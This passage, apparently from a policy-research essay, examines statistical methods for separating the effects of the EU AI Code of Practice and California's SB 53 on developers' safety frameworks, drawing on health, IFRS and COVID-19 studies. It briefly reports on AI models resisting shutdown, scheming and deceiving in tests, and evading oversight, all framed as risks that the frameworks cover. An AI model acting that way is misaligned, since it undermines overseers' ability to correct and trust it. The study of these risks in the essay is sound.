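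*Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) warns that standard errors can be far too small if the analysis ignores this persistence, which makes researchers overconfident in their estimates. In simulations from *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a planning formula that allows for correlation over time predicted a study's chance of detecting an effect almost exactly when no units dropped out. This suggests that researchers can anticipate the problem, although a better formula doesn't add information to the data.

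Even with a proper comparison group, more measurements help only up to a point. *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies* (2022) gives a formula for studies that compare exposed and unexposed units, assuming a constant difference between the groups and equal correlation between all measurements of the same unit. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. As the number of measurements grows without limit, power rises only to

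Φ( √(N·p·(1 − p))·|b| / √(σ²·ρ) − 1.96 )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets, N is the number of units, p the share of them that are exposed, b the effect, σ² here the variance of the outcome and ρ the correlation between measurements of the same unit. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance test.

Suppose a study follows seven developers, three of them under a rule that shifts the outcome by one standard deviation. If repeated measurements of the same developer have a correlation of 0.8, the study has at most a 31% chance of detecting the effect, however many measurements it takes. To raise that chance to 80%, a common target, it would need at least 26 developers in total, with the same share under the rule. The effects of the frontier rules are even harder to detect, because the rules leave no unexposed group among the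 major developers.

The seven developers also may not provide seven independent pieces of evidence, because they read the same research and react to the same incidents. According to *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), standard errors may be too small when shocks hit all units at once, even if the researcher has accounted for correlation over time within each unit. A longer window would help estimate the trend, but it would only add months when neither rule or both rules applied.

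### Leaving a rule out, or putting it in

A researcher estimating the effect of SB 53 can include the Code in the equation or leave it out. Leaving it out biases the estimate, so it is wrong on average and more data won't correct it. Including it removes that bias if the equation is otherwise right, but makes the estimate imprecise. Evidence for Action's *Evaluating the health effects of co-occurring social policies* calls this choice a conundrum.

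In the 18-month example, suppose each rule adds three items and there is no trend. An equation that omits the Code estimates SB 53's effect by comparing January to June 2026 with the previous 12 months. The Code was on in only five of those 12 months, so the estimate includes 7/12 of the Code's effect and comes to 4.75 items, which is too high. If the researcher also fits a straight-line trend, the estimate falls to about 1.8 items, which is too low, because the trend line absorbs much of the rise that the Code caused. Omitting one rule can therefore bias the estimate for the other in either direction.

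Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, used simulations to measure this bias. They took real opioid death rates for the 50 US states from 1999 to 2016 and randomly picked 5 or 30 states to adopt two imaginary policies. They then changed those states' death rates by known amounts and checked whether standard statistical models recovered the effects, using 5,000 simulated datasets for each setting.

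When the second policy was left out and the two policies started at most a year apart, an autoregressive model, which adjusts for the previous year's death rate, overestimated the main policy's effect by 82%. A fixed-effects model, with terms for state and year, overestimated it by 90%. The paper's abstract gives the bias as above 85%. With a bias of 82%, a policy that cuts deaths by 10% would seem to cut them by about 18%. When the policies started three to four years apart, the bias fell to about −7% in the autoregressive model but was still 45% in the fixed-effects model.

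Including both policies cut the autoregressive model's bias to less than 2% at every interval, though its estimates were notably less precise when the dates were close. That result assumed that the order of the policies varied from state to state. When one policy always came first, as the Code did, even the model with both policies overestimated the earlier policy's effect by 11% to 23% and underestimated the later one's by 6% to 24%, because it attributed some of the later policy's effect to the earlier one. Griffin and colleagues explain that a fixed order provides less information because the later policy never appears without the earlier one.

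The exact figures of 82% and 90% are specific to opioid deaths and to the effect sizes in the simulations, so they don't apply directly to the Code and SB 53. The simulations also had an important advantage over the frontier case, because at least 20 states never adopted either policy and so provided a comparison for what would have happened without the policies.

Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021) study loss of precision in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*. They started from 55 studies of social policies and health published in 2019 and found 13 usable databases on such policies, covering subjects from tobacco control to family leave. For each of 502 policies, they measured how well the other policies in the same database predicted where and when it was in force. They report this as R², the share of a policy's variation that the other policies explain. An R² of 0 means that a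 policy's timing is unrelated to that of the others, and an R² of 1 means that its separate effect can't be estimated.

For 65% of the policies, R² was above 0.90. Child benefits overlapped least, with a median R² of 0.19. In an ordinary linear regression, variance inflation is 1/(1 − R²), so an R² of 0.90 makes the variance of a policy's estimated effect ten times as large. In the 18-month example, with the trend among the predictors, the equivalent R² values are 0.76 for the Code and 0.73 for SB 53. For policies that are either on or off, Matthay and colleagues used a substitute for R² that doesn't convert to variance inflation as directly.

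They therefore used a simulation to estimate the loss of precision. They generated an outcome that the policy of interest did not affect, estimated the policy's effect using the real adoption dates, and compared the estimate's variance with the variance after randomly shuffling each policy's values across places and times. Overlap raised the variance by a median factor of 57, which makes standard errors about 7.5 times as large. The smallest increase in variance was 7%, for child tax rebates. For many family leave policies, the estimates were close to meaningless.

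Overlap between policies probably accounts for only part of the factor of 57, because the regressions also contained terms for place and time, and the shuffling broke each policy's link to those terms as well as to the other policies. Some databases list dozens of provisions of a single law, and a study of one outcome might need to adjust for only a few. But the analysis covered one subject at a time, so it missed overlap between, say, tobacco and alcohol policies.

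The inflation is far smaller in the 18-month example because it has only two rules and assumes a straight-line trend. Many health researchers can allow a free term for every period and still get an estimate, however poor, but doing so with the Code and SB 53 would give no estimate.

Many researchers have accepted the bias. Griffin and colleagues cite a review of 145 studies of US opioid policies, 94 of which didn't adjust for any other policy. *What to Do When Everything Happens at Once* (Matthay, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2021) reviews remedies, most of which require a different research question or some difference between the policies.

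Including both rules in the regression can also add bias if their effects change over time. Suppose the Code adds two items in late 2025 and four in 2026, as developers get used to writing the reports it requires, while SB 53 has no effect. The equation allows the Code only one constant effect, so with no trend, the other two items are wrongly attributed to SB 53. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille call this contamination. They re-examined a study of two US daycare regulations, one on directors' schooling and one on staff numbers. The largest possible bias in the estimate for the schooling rule was almost five times as large with both rules in the regression as with that rule alone.

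### Three questions about a rule's effect

"The effect of SB 53" can mean at least three things: the effect the law would have alone, its combined effect with the Code, or what it adds when the Code is already in place. The equation above doesn't distinguish between these because it assumes that a rule has the same effect whether or not another rule is present. That seems unlikely when the rules require similar things.

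Suppose the Code alone would lead a developer to cover six more checklist items, and SB 53 alone would also add six, but five of the items are the same. Together the rules add seven items, so each adds only one if the other is already in place. A critic could correctly say that SB 53 achieved almost nothing beyond the Code, and a supporter could correctly say that SB 53 alone would have done as much as the Code alone.

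| Question | Comparison it needs | Months available |
|---|---|---|
| What does the Code do alone? | Code only, against neither | August to December 2025, against January to July 2025 |
| What does SB 53 do alone? | SB 53 only, against neither | None |
| What do the rules do together? | Both, against neither | January to June 2026, against January to July 2025 |
| What does SB 53 add to the Code? | Both, against Code only | January to June 2026, against August to December 2025 |
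| What would the Code add to SB 53? | Both, against SB 53 only | None |

Researchers normally handle overlap between two rules by adding an interaction term, here C_it × S_it. But SB 53 never applies without the Code, so this product equals S_it in every month and the two terms are collinear. The data can at best show what SB 53 adds to the Code. For a Californian legislator deciding whether to keep the law, that is arguably more useful than knowing SB 53's effect on its own, since California can't switch off the EU's rules. But a country outside the EU can't learn from it what a law like SB 53 would achieve if the Code didn't exist.

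Researchers can answer all of these questions when policies come in every combination. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping Policy Interventions*, studied fraud prosecutions and bans on new providers, two measures against excessive spending on home health care in the US. Both measures, one or neither applied, depending on the place and date. They found that each measure substantially reduced the use of home health care and that the two interacted only modestly. The three frontier rules, counting the RAISE Act, have eight possible combinations, and three of them occur in the 18 months.

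A researcher who estimates only the joint effect of the Code and SB 53 doesn't have to divide the credit between them. In the 18-month example, the joint effect has a smaller variance than either separate effect if the trend is known. But estimating it means comparing periods whose midpoints are 11.5 months apart, about twice the distance for either rule, so any error in the trend's slope matters about twice as much. If the researcher has to estimate a straight-line trend from the same data, the variance of the joint effect rises to 2.7σ², compared with 0.99σ² for the Code and 0.91σ² for what SB 53 adds.

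## How have overlapping policies been separated in other fields?

Researchers in health and economics have separated overlapping policies mainly by finding people, firms or places that got one policy without the other. When none existed, they changed the question or relied on stronger assumptions.

### Methods from health research

In *What to Do When Everything Happens at Once*, Matthay and colleagues reviewed methods for separating the effects of overlapping policies and looked at how 55 studies of social policies and health had used them. Only 17 reported checking whether related policies had changed at the same time. At least 21 others reported no such check but used a method that helps separate the effects, though they may have chosen it for other reasons.

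The most obvious method is to adjust for the other policies by including them in the same equation. For example, a study of texting-while-driving bans and traffic injuries adjusted for speed limits, seat belt requirements and licensing rules. Adjustment needs enough places or periods with different combinations of policies, because otherwise the equation extrapolates to combinations that never occurred. If two policies always apply in the same places and periods, or the adjusted estimates are extremely imprecise, the researcher has to ask a different question. The Code and SB 53 are close to this situation, since the EU duties applied without SB 53 for only five months and SB 53 has never applied without them.

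A researcher can also restrict the sample to cases where the policy of interest varies and the others don't. Liu and colleagues wanted to study food stamps, but many recipients also get help from a separate nutrition programme for women, infants and children. They compared people who were in both programmes with people who were only in the second, so the second programme couldn't explain the difference between the groups.

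A researcher can do something similar in the 18-month example from the previous section. They can study SB 53 using only the 11 months from August 2025 to June 2026, when the EU duties always applied, and the Code using only the 12 months of 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The trend then has to be straight for only 11 or 12 months instead of 18, but because there are fewer months to estimate it from, the variance of the estimated effect rises from 0.91σ² to 1.47σ² for SB 53 and from 0.99σ² to 1.29σ² for the Code. Restricting the sample also doesn't create a comparison group.

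Researchers can also choose an outcome or a group that only one policy is likely to affect. The US Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, has often changed at the same time as other welfare policies. Families usually receive the credit between February and April, and other benefits don't follow that pattern, so Rehkopf and colleagues compared the health of eligible and ineligible people in those months and in the rest of the year. As a check, they repeated the analysis with the wrong months and with health measures that don't change from month to month, and found no effect in either case.

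This method needs a rule-specific provision (a duty found in only one of the rules in force at the time) and an outcome that researchers can observe. The 2025 rules contain a few such provisions. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, while the Code requires signatories to share theirs with the AI Office. A rise in publication in January 2026 would therefore point to SB 53 more than to the Code, though developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. It also wouldn't show whether SB 53 had made anyone run better tests.

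A researcher can measure a policy's strength instead of just recording it as on or off. Many US states change their unemployment policies together, but the generosity of benefits varies enough for researchers to study its effect on health. For the frontier rules, one could try the share of a developer's revenue that comes from the EU, on the theory that companies with more to lose there respond more to the Code. But a developer with 5% of its revenue from the EU has the same duties as one with 50%, and the two companies probably differ in many other ways.

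A researcher using Bayesian methods first draws on outside knowledge to state how large each policy's effect is likely to be (the prior), then updates this with the data. This can give stable estimates where ordinary regression fails. Harper did this for seat belt laws, for which earlier studies existed. There are no earlier estimates for frontier AI laws, so a prior would mostly reflect the researcher's opinion, and with so little data it could determine the result.

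Some researchers combine the policies into an index. The simplest index counts how many policies are in force, while others give more weight to policies that experts consider stronger. Erickson and colleagues used a related method to sort US states into four groups by their positions on 18 alcohol policies, and found that the groups differed in how much people drank. An index works if places have different scores at the same time. But the major developers would all go from 0 to 1 in August 2025 and from 1 to 2 in January 2026. Over the 18 months, the correlation between this index and time is 0.94, which is higher than for either rule alone. If the researcher also fits a straight-line trend, the variance of the index's estimated effect is almost nine times what it would be if the index were unrelated to time. A researcher who uses an unweighted index also has to assume that the Code and SB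 53 have equal effects, though whether they do is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

Finally, researchers can estimate the joint effect of all the policies, which is useful to a legislature that plans to adopt a whole package. They need some observations with every policy in force and some with none. The 2025 rules supply both, but only from different periods. *Epidemiologic approaches to policy research* (2026) reports growing interest in alternatives to studying policies one at a time, although most studies still take that approach.

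Two of the reviewers call randomisation the best solution in their summary for Evidence for Action, for instance by staggering a policy's start dates at random. In one of the 55 studies, the government introduced a national policy in randomly chosen groups of villages. The EU, California and New York did not randomise where or when their rules took effect.

### Accounting standards and their enforcement

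Researchers largely succeeded in separating the effects of mandatory International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) from those of overlapping policies. An EU regulation required most listed companies to use these common accounting standards for fiscal years starting on or after 1 January 2005. Several studies then found that European shares had become more liquid, meaning cheaper to trade. The natural conclusion was that better accounting had made companies more transparent.

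However, the regulation also required governments to make sure companies complied, and let each government decide how. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK substantially tightened enforcement at about the same time. (Norway isn't in the EU but follows its market rules.) In Germany, a new panel examined about 130 companies in each of its first two years and found errors in roughly a third of them. Liquidity could have risen because of the new standards, the stricter enforcement or both.

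Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, separated these explanations with data from 2001 to 2009. Their main sample has 613,752 quarterly observations of companies in 56 countries, 35 with mandatory IFRS and 21 without. They asked regulators and accountants in these countries whether and when enforcement had changed substantially. They measured liquidity by the bid-ask spread, which is the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share, and by a measure that combined the spread with three other indicators of trading costs.

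Across all countries, the switch to IFRS had no significant effect on liquidity. Liquidity improved in the EU, but only in the five countries that tightened enforcement at the same time. It rose there by 18% to 23% on the combined measure. For the average company, annual trading costs fell by $0.35 million to $1.5 million, depending on how they are measured.

The European countries were also adopting new rules on insider trading and other market issues in those years, so Christensen and colleagues had to rule these out as causes too. They used the fact that companies end their fiscal years in different months. In their data, a company whose year ended in December 2005 came under the new standards from the first quarter of 2006, and one whose year ended in June 2006 from the third quarter. Some companies also didn't have to adopt IFRS yet, or at all. The equation could therefore include a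 separate term for every country in every quarter, which absorbed anything that affected all of a country's companies at once, and the effect in the five countries remained.

In the previous section, the same kind of term made the Code's effect impossible to estimate, because the EU duties began for all major developers in the same month. The nearest equivalent to a fiscal year-end is the date of a developer's next major release, when SB 53 first requires it to report on a new model. But a developer could move a release because of the law, while most companies had presumably chosen their fiscal year-ends long before IFRS.

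Another possible explanation was that IFRS works only in well-governed countries, which all five are. But other countries with good regulators and no enforcement change generally showed no improvement. Australia, for instance, had an enforcement system similar to the UK's and adopted IFRS without a significant rise in liquidity. One version of the analysis did find a significant improvement in well-regulated EU countries outside the five. Christensen and colleagues suggest that smaller changes in enforcement, such as Denmark's, could explain it.

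The strongest evidence comes from countries that made the two changes at different times. Sweden adopted IFRS in 2005 and tightened enforcement in 2007. Hong Kong and Turkey also adopted IFRS first and tightened enforcement later. Japan tightened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS. The table gives the results on the combined measure from the part of the study that includes these countries.

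| What changed | Where | Change in liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS and enforcement together | The five European countries | Up 24% |
| IFRS alone | Countries that didn't tighten enforcement at the same time | No significant change |
| Enforcement alone, in an IFRS country | Sweden, Hong Kong, Turkey and a few others | Up 16% |
| Enforcement alone, without IFRS | Japan | Up 15% |

Companies that had chosen to use IFRS before 2005 provide a further test, because the mandate hardly changed their accounting but stricter enforcement affected them as much as other companies. Their liquidity also rose, again only in the five countries, and by about as much as that of companies using IFRS for the first time. If the new standards had added much to the effect of enforcement, the first-time users should have gained more.

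All seven major frontier AI developers had at least a draft safety framework before the Code and SB 53, so they resemble the companies that adopted IFRS early. For them, SB 53 mostly made existing promises enforceable. A similar study of the AI rules would also need major developers without a framework, to measure the effect of requiring one, but there weren't any.

The IFRS study still depends on judgement, because Christensen and colleagues decided which enforcement changes counted as substantial, and those changes differed from country to country. Germany also tightened its audit rules in 2005, so auditing could explain part of the apparent effect of enforcement there. Governments had also chosen their own reforms. Testing whether IFRS and enforcement reinforce each other would require data on all four combinations of the two, assigned independently, and Christensen and colleagues say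 that such data doesn't exist.

Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, read the same results differently. They argue that the evidence, taken at face value, suggests that both changes increased liquidity and that the combination increased it most. The estimated effect was 24% for both changes and 15% or 16% for enforcement alone, which seems to support their reading, but the difference between 24% and 16% isn't statistically significant. A simpler model that Christensen and colleagues report in a footnote gives some support to each side. In that model, IFRS alone had no significant effect, while the extra gain from having both changes was significant for bid-ask spreads but not for the combined measure. So the study makes it unlikely that the new standards alone caused the improvement, but it doesn't establish how much they added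 to the effect of enforcement.

### COVID-19 measures in the spring of 2020

European governments responded to the first wave of COVID-19 with several measures within weeks. Flaxman and colleagues (2020), a team at Imperial College London, studied five of them in 11 countries: self-isolation, social distancing, bans on public events, school closures and lockdown. They estimated how each measure changed the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. According to *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies*, the team worked backwards from reported deaths, which are considered more reliable than reported cases.

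*The coronavirus response* quotes the two best-known findings of Flaxman and colleagues, that lockdown had reduced transmission by 81% (interval 75% to 87%) and that the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths. They also warned that the measures had come so close together that the "individual effects of other interventions are not identifiable". Their paper quickly became influential, and the Belgian state reportedly used it in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

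How could one effect be estimated so precisely when the other four weren't identifiable? A made-up example shows why the effects are hard to separate. Suppose R falls from 4 to 0.8, a drop of 80%, while a country introduces five measures. One measure could have cut transmission by 80% while the others had no effect. Or each could have cut it by 27.5%, since five successive cuts of that size leave about 20% of the original. If all five began on the same day, researchers couldn't distinguish these two cases with any amount of data. If they began a few days apart, R would fall in one drop in the first case and in five steps in the second, but people die at different intervals after infection, so the steps would blur together in the death figures.

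When the data can't separate the effects of several measures, the prior determines how the total effect is divided among them. Each measure's effect can be written as a number a, where the measure multiplies R by e^(−a). The five numbers have to add up to 1.61 to produce the 80% drop. Under one kind of prior, a set of effects is less plausible the larger the sum of their squares. Under another, it is less plausible the larger the sum of their square roots.

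| Explanation | Sum of squares | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| One measure did everything | 2.59 | 1.27 |
| Five measures did the same | 0.52 | 2.84 |

The first prior favours five equal effects and the second favours a single large one, although both explanations produce the same fall in R.

According to *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Flaxman and colleagues' prior had a different formula from the second one here but also favoured a few large changes over several small ones. The paper also criticises two other features of their model. R could change only when a government introduced a measure, so the model couldn't represent people becoming more careful on their own between announcements. R also couldn't change after lockdown, so if transmission kept falling for some other reason, the model had to attribute that fall to lockdown or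 an earlier measure.

These choices affected the conclusions. In Flaxman and colleagues' analysis, fatal infections rose until just before lockdown, and R fell below 1 only afterwards. The UK paper's reconstruction appears to contradict this, and its title raises the question of whether infections were already declining before the UK lockdowns. Both analyses used the same estimates of the time from infection to death, so those estimates can't explain the disagreement.

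Soltesz and colleagues (2020) made the broader criticism in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. They ran simulations with the original model's code and concluded that the model couldn't reliably measure how effective each intervention had been. They didn't dispute that the measures had reduced the spread of the virus. In a published reply, Flaxman and colleagues stood by their finding that lockdown had a large effect. Both sides thus accepted that the data couldn't separate the effects of the other four measures, but they still disagreed about whether lockdown was an exception.

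The joint estimate of 3.1 million prevented deaths does not require dividing the credit among the measures, but it assumes that R would have stayed at its starting level without them. If people would have stayed at home anyway once hospitals filled up, the measures prevented fewer deaths than estimated.

The accounting study could separate the two changes because some countries made one without the other, and some companies were already using the new standards when enforcement tightened. In the COVID-19 study, almost every country adopted almost all the measures within a few weeks, so the separate estimates depended largely on the model's assumptions. Sweden never had a lockdown and was the closest thing to a comparison, but a single country can differ from the other ten in too many ways to isolate the effect of lockdowns.

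The frontier rules are more like the COVID-19 measures. The EU duties began five months before SB 53's, a longer gap than European governments left between measures in 2020. But those governments acted on different dates from one another, while each AI rule took effect for all the major developers at once. Anyone who attributes separate effects to the Code and SB 53 should therefore repeat the analysis with different assumptions to see whether the estimates change, as they did in the previous section's checklist example.

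## When did developers start to respond to each rule?

A company may respond to a rule before its duties begin, because it has read the drafts and wants to be ready, or afterwards, because nobody can penalise it yet. The 18-month example assumed that developers respond in the month when the duties begin. An analyst who picks the wrong month can get a badly wrong estimate, even if no other rule took effect and models didn't improve over the same period.

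### How the start date changes the estimate

Suppose a developer covers 8 items on the safety checklist and would have stayed at 8 without SB 53. After Newsom signs the law at the end of September 2025, the developer adds 2 items a month for three months. It reaches 14 in December and stays there, so the law's true effect is 6 items.

| Comparison | Average before | Average after | Estimated effect |
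|---|---|---|---|
| Three months either side of 1 January 2026 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Six months either side of 1 January 2026 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Six months either side of the signing | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| July to September 2025 against January to June 2026 | 8 | 14 | 6 |

The first two estimates are too small because the "before" period already contains part of the response. The shortest window misses two-thirds of the effect, although researchers often prefer short windows because less else can change in them. Fitting a trend gives an even worse estimate. A straight line through July to December, extended into 2026, predicts an average of 17.5 items for January to June. The developer covers 14, so the law seems to have reduced disclosure by 3.5 items.

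The last comparison gives the right answer by leaving out October to December, but the researcher has to know that the response began in October. It also leaves more time for other changes, because the midpoints of its two periods are 7.5 months apart, while those in the first comparison are three months apart. An unrelated rise of 0.25 items a month would add 1.9 items to the estimate instead of 0.75.

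Early responses also shift credit from one rule to another. The Code applied without SB 53 for five months, including October to December 2025. If the Code had no effect on this developer, its averages for the three periods of the 18-month example would be 8, 10.4 and 14. An analyst using the application dates would still credit the Code with 2.4 items, and SB 53 with only 3.6.

In studies with a comparison group, researchers can check whether places that adopted a policy diverged from the others before adopting it. That check isn't possible for the frontier rules.

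### What developers knew in advance

Developers had plenty of warning about the EU duties. The EU enacted the AI Act in 2024, according to an article on the Code by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Drafts of the Code circulated from late 2024, and model providers commented on them. The chairs of the drafting groups accepted comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 30 March, more than three months before the Commission published the final text. METR (2025) wrote a sample safety framework based on the third draft, as a developer's own lawyers could have done, and later replaced it with one based on the final Code.

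Developers had already seen what a strict California law might look like in SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he left open the prospect of a law, writing in his veto message that the state couldn't afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His expert group's final report, in June 2025, covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Developers could therefore prepare for the general idea of SB 53 before Wiener expanded the bill in July, but not for its details, which changed as late as September.

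Developers were also doing much of what SB 53 requires before it became law. The legislature states in the bill's findings that leading developers already published safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 and wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies were already doing.

The law may therefore have had little left to change, but some of the earlier practice may have been a response to the prospect of regulation. The companies made their promises in Seoul in the same year that the EU enacted the AI Act and California's legislature passed SB 1047. If they hoped to prepare for laws, or to make laws seem unnecessary, then the "voluntary" baseline includes some effect of regulation. No analyst could attribute that effect to the Code or SB 53 in particular.

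### Three documents from late 2025

Any date between 12 June 2025 and 27 March 2026 is within six weeks of at least one event in the first section's table of dates. Publishing something shortly before or after one of these events is therefore very weak evidence that the event influenced the company. Each of the three documents below has several possible causes that fit its date.

| Document | Rules that fit the date | Other causes that fit the date |
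|---|---|---|
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | The Code and the EU duties; preparation for SB 53 | An overdue promise to update the February draft; the need to cover current models |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | The Code and the EU duties; preparation for SB 53 | Its usual revision schedule; worrying behaviour by recent models; its own research |
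| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | SB 53; the Code and the EU duties; preparation for New York's law | Its existing policy and reporting practices |

xAI finished its framework 18 days after the EU duties began, and it had recently signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Going by the date alone, the Code looks like the best explanation. But in its draft of 20 February, xAI (2025) had promised an updated version within three months, so the August document was three months late. The draft also applied only to models not yet in development. That excluded Grok 4, whose training started around September 2024 according to xAI's later data disclosure. xAI thus had reasons of its own to finish the job.

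I think the text is only weak evidence that xAI was responding to the Code. The August version (xAI, 2025) doesn't mention the EU, the Code or SB 53, and Zhu found no public explanation of the changes. The phrase "risk acceptance criteria", which is new since February, may reflect the Code because it is close to the Code's vocabulary, but it is also a common term in risk management. It describes two criteria. The first requires a model to lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and xAI had already given "<50%" as an example value in the draft. The second, which requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, does seem to be new.

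Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework seven weeks after the EU duties began and a week before Newsom signed SB 53. It would probably have published something around then anyway, since its four versions came out roughly seven to nine months apart, according to the blog post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company's own explanation, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), cited work with outside experts and lessons learned, and didn't centre on law. The new version also dealt with models that might resist shutdown, and Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) connected this to recent models that had schemed and deceived in tests.

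The best evidence of a response to the Code is Google DeepMind's new "harmful manipulation" category. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the Code, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation. This suggests a response to the Code rather than to SB 53, but DeepMind may have added the category because of its own interests. Google DeepMind (2026) also ran experiments on whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour, and described the new threshold as exploratory.

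Other signatories didn't add manipulation to their frameworks at the same time. In its December 2025 overview, METR listed manipulation among the threats covered by Google DeepMind's framework but not by those of the other six major developers, five of which had signed the Code. Another change in version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework conflicts with the Code, under which risk tiers should be measurable. Zhu shows that DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates, but the new version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates".

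The case for a law is much stronger with Anthropic's document. Anthropic published it 13 days before SB 53 took effect and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic itself called it a compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". (Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the same day, presumably by coincidence.)

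The wording also suggests a response to SB 53. Anthropic commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, and Zhu describes this commitment as following the statute almost verbatim. Zhu could check only the July 2026 version because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts. But the changelog lists no revision of that passage, so if the changelog is complete, the wording goes back to December.

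Anthropic probably published this document, and did so in December, because of SB 53. The law explains less of the content, much of which Anthropic said had evolved from practices it had followed for years. The Code may also have had some influence. Anthropic's March 2026 revision referred to "systemic" risks, the EU's term, and added tiers for harmful manipulation.

### What statutory wording can show

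A framework can resemble a rule because the rule's drafters copied what developers were already doing. Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 codified voluntary commitments, and Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that the frameworks required by the Code build on Anthropic's own scaling policy. An analyst should therefore look for details that a company is unlikely to have chosen by itself, and check whether older versions of its framework include them.

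xAI's next framework, of 30 December 2025, is a good example. In it, xAI (2025) stated that the framework complies with SB 53 and quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition includes a limit of $1 billion in damage, which proves nothing, because xAI had used the same figure in February, five months before Wiener expanded the bill. The number of victims is more telling. xAI had previously focused on events with more than 100 deaths, and the new definition covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

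xAI's additions also match items that SB 53 requires a framework to address:

- national and international standards
- security practices for model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model)
- reviews before deployment
- reviews of risks such as a model evading oversight, before extensive internal use.

Together with the explicit reference to the law, this leaves little doubt that SB 53 shaped the document.

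But both numerical thresholds stayed the same. A new sentence about pre-deployment reviews could mean that xAI had just introduced them, or that it was describing reviews it had always done. A company can meet SB 53's duty to describe its approach without changing that approach. The law does prohibit large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This makes such a sentence somewhat better evidence, since January 2026, that the reviews take place, but it isn't evidence that they started because of the law.

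A company can also cite regulation as its reason for doing less. In February 2026 Microsoft changed how often it discusses improvements to its framework, from every six months to at least every twelve months. It said the change was to "align with regulatory obligations" (quoted in Zhu). Both SB 53 and the Code require a review at least once a year, so we have good evidence that regulation influenced the change, but we can't tell which rule did. The same is true of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework from May 2026, which OpenAI says it designed to meet the requirements of both.

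### When developers respond late

Some companies may instead have responded late, doing only the minimum during the first year of the EU duties because the AI Office couldn't yet penalise anyone. The accounting study in the previous section gives some reason to expect this, since the new standards alone brought no significant improvement while stricter enforcement did.

Some of the documents fit this pattern. In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) cited the Code's Safety and Security chapter by name, which it hadn't done in August or December 2025. This was almost eleven months after the duties began and 33 days before enforcement. In the same version, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a qualitative test of whether each "systemic risk", a term from the Code, is acceptable. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework 66 days before enforcement.

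However, a company may respond to a rule long before it publishes anything. OpenAI describes its public document as a summary of the full framework that the Code requires, and it may have written the full framework months earlier. A company that needs nine months to hire evaluators and build tests has to start in November 2025 to be ready for enforcement in August 2026. An outsider who saw the hiring could take it for a slow response to the EU duties or an early response to SB 53.

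A delayed response can shift credit to a later rule, the opposite of what anticipation does. Suppose, in another invented example, that SB 53 has no effect and the Code adds six checklist items, but only from May 2026, as enforcement approaches. A developer that starts at 8 items then averages 8 from January to July 2025, 8 from August to December, and 10 from January to June 2026. An analyst using the application dates would conclude that the Code had no effect and that SB 53 added two items.

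## Which differences between the rules allow a comparison?

The rules differ in what they require and whom they cover, and these differences are useful because dates alone can't show which rule a developer was responding to. If the Code changed how developers test their models, the change should be largest for risks that only the Code covers. If SB 53 changed what developers publish, the change should be smaller at companies that SB 53 exempts.

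The rules have a lot in common, which limits the number of possible comparisons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, including the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. All nine involve writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing risks and reducing them. According to CSIS, they are similar because the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped shape most of them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired one of the Code's working groups.

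Because of this shared history, a duty found in only one final text may also have appeared in a draft of another. For example, the draft of SB 53 still required audits in August 2025, so a developer that looked for outside evaluators that month could have been following the Code or preparing for SB 53. SB 53 is the less likely reason, because its audits would not have started until 2030.

### Provisions found only in the Code

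The clearest difference in subject matter is harmful manipulation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers. Signatories must define risk tiers for it, but for risks the Code doesn't name, they can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

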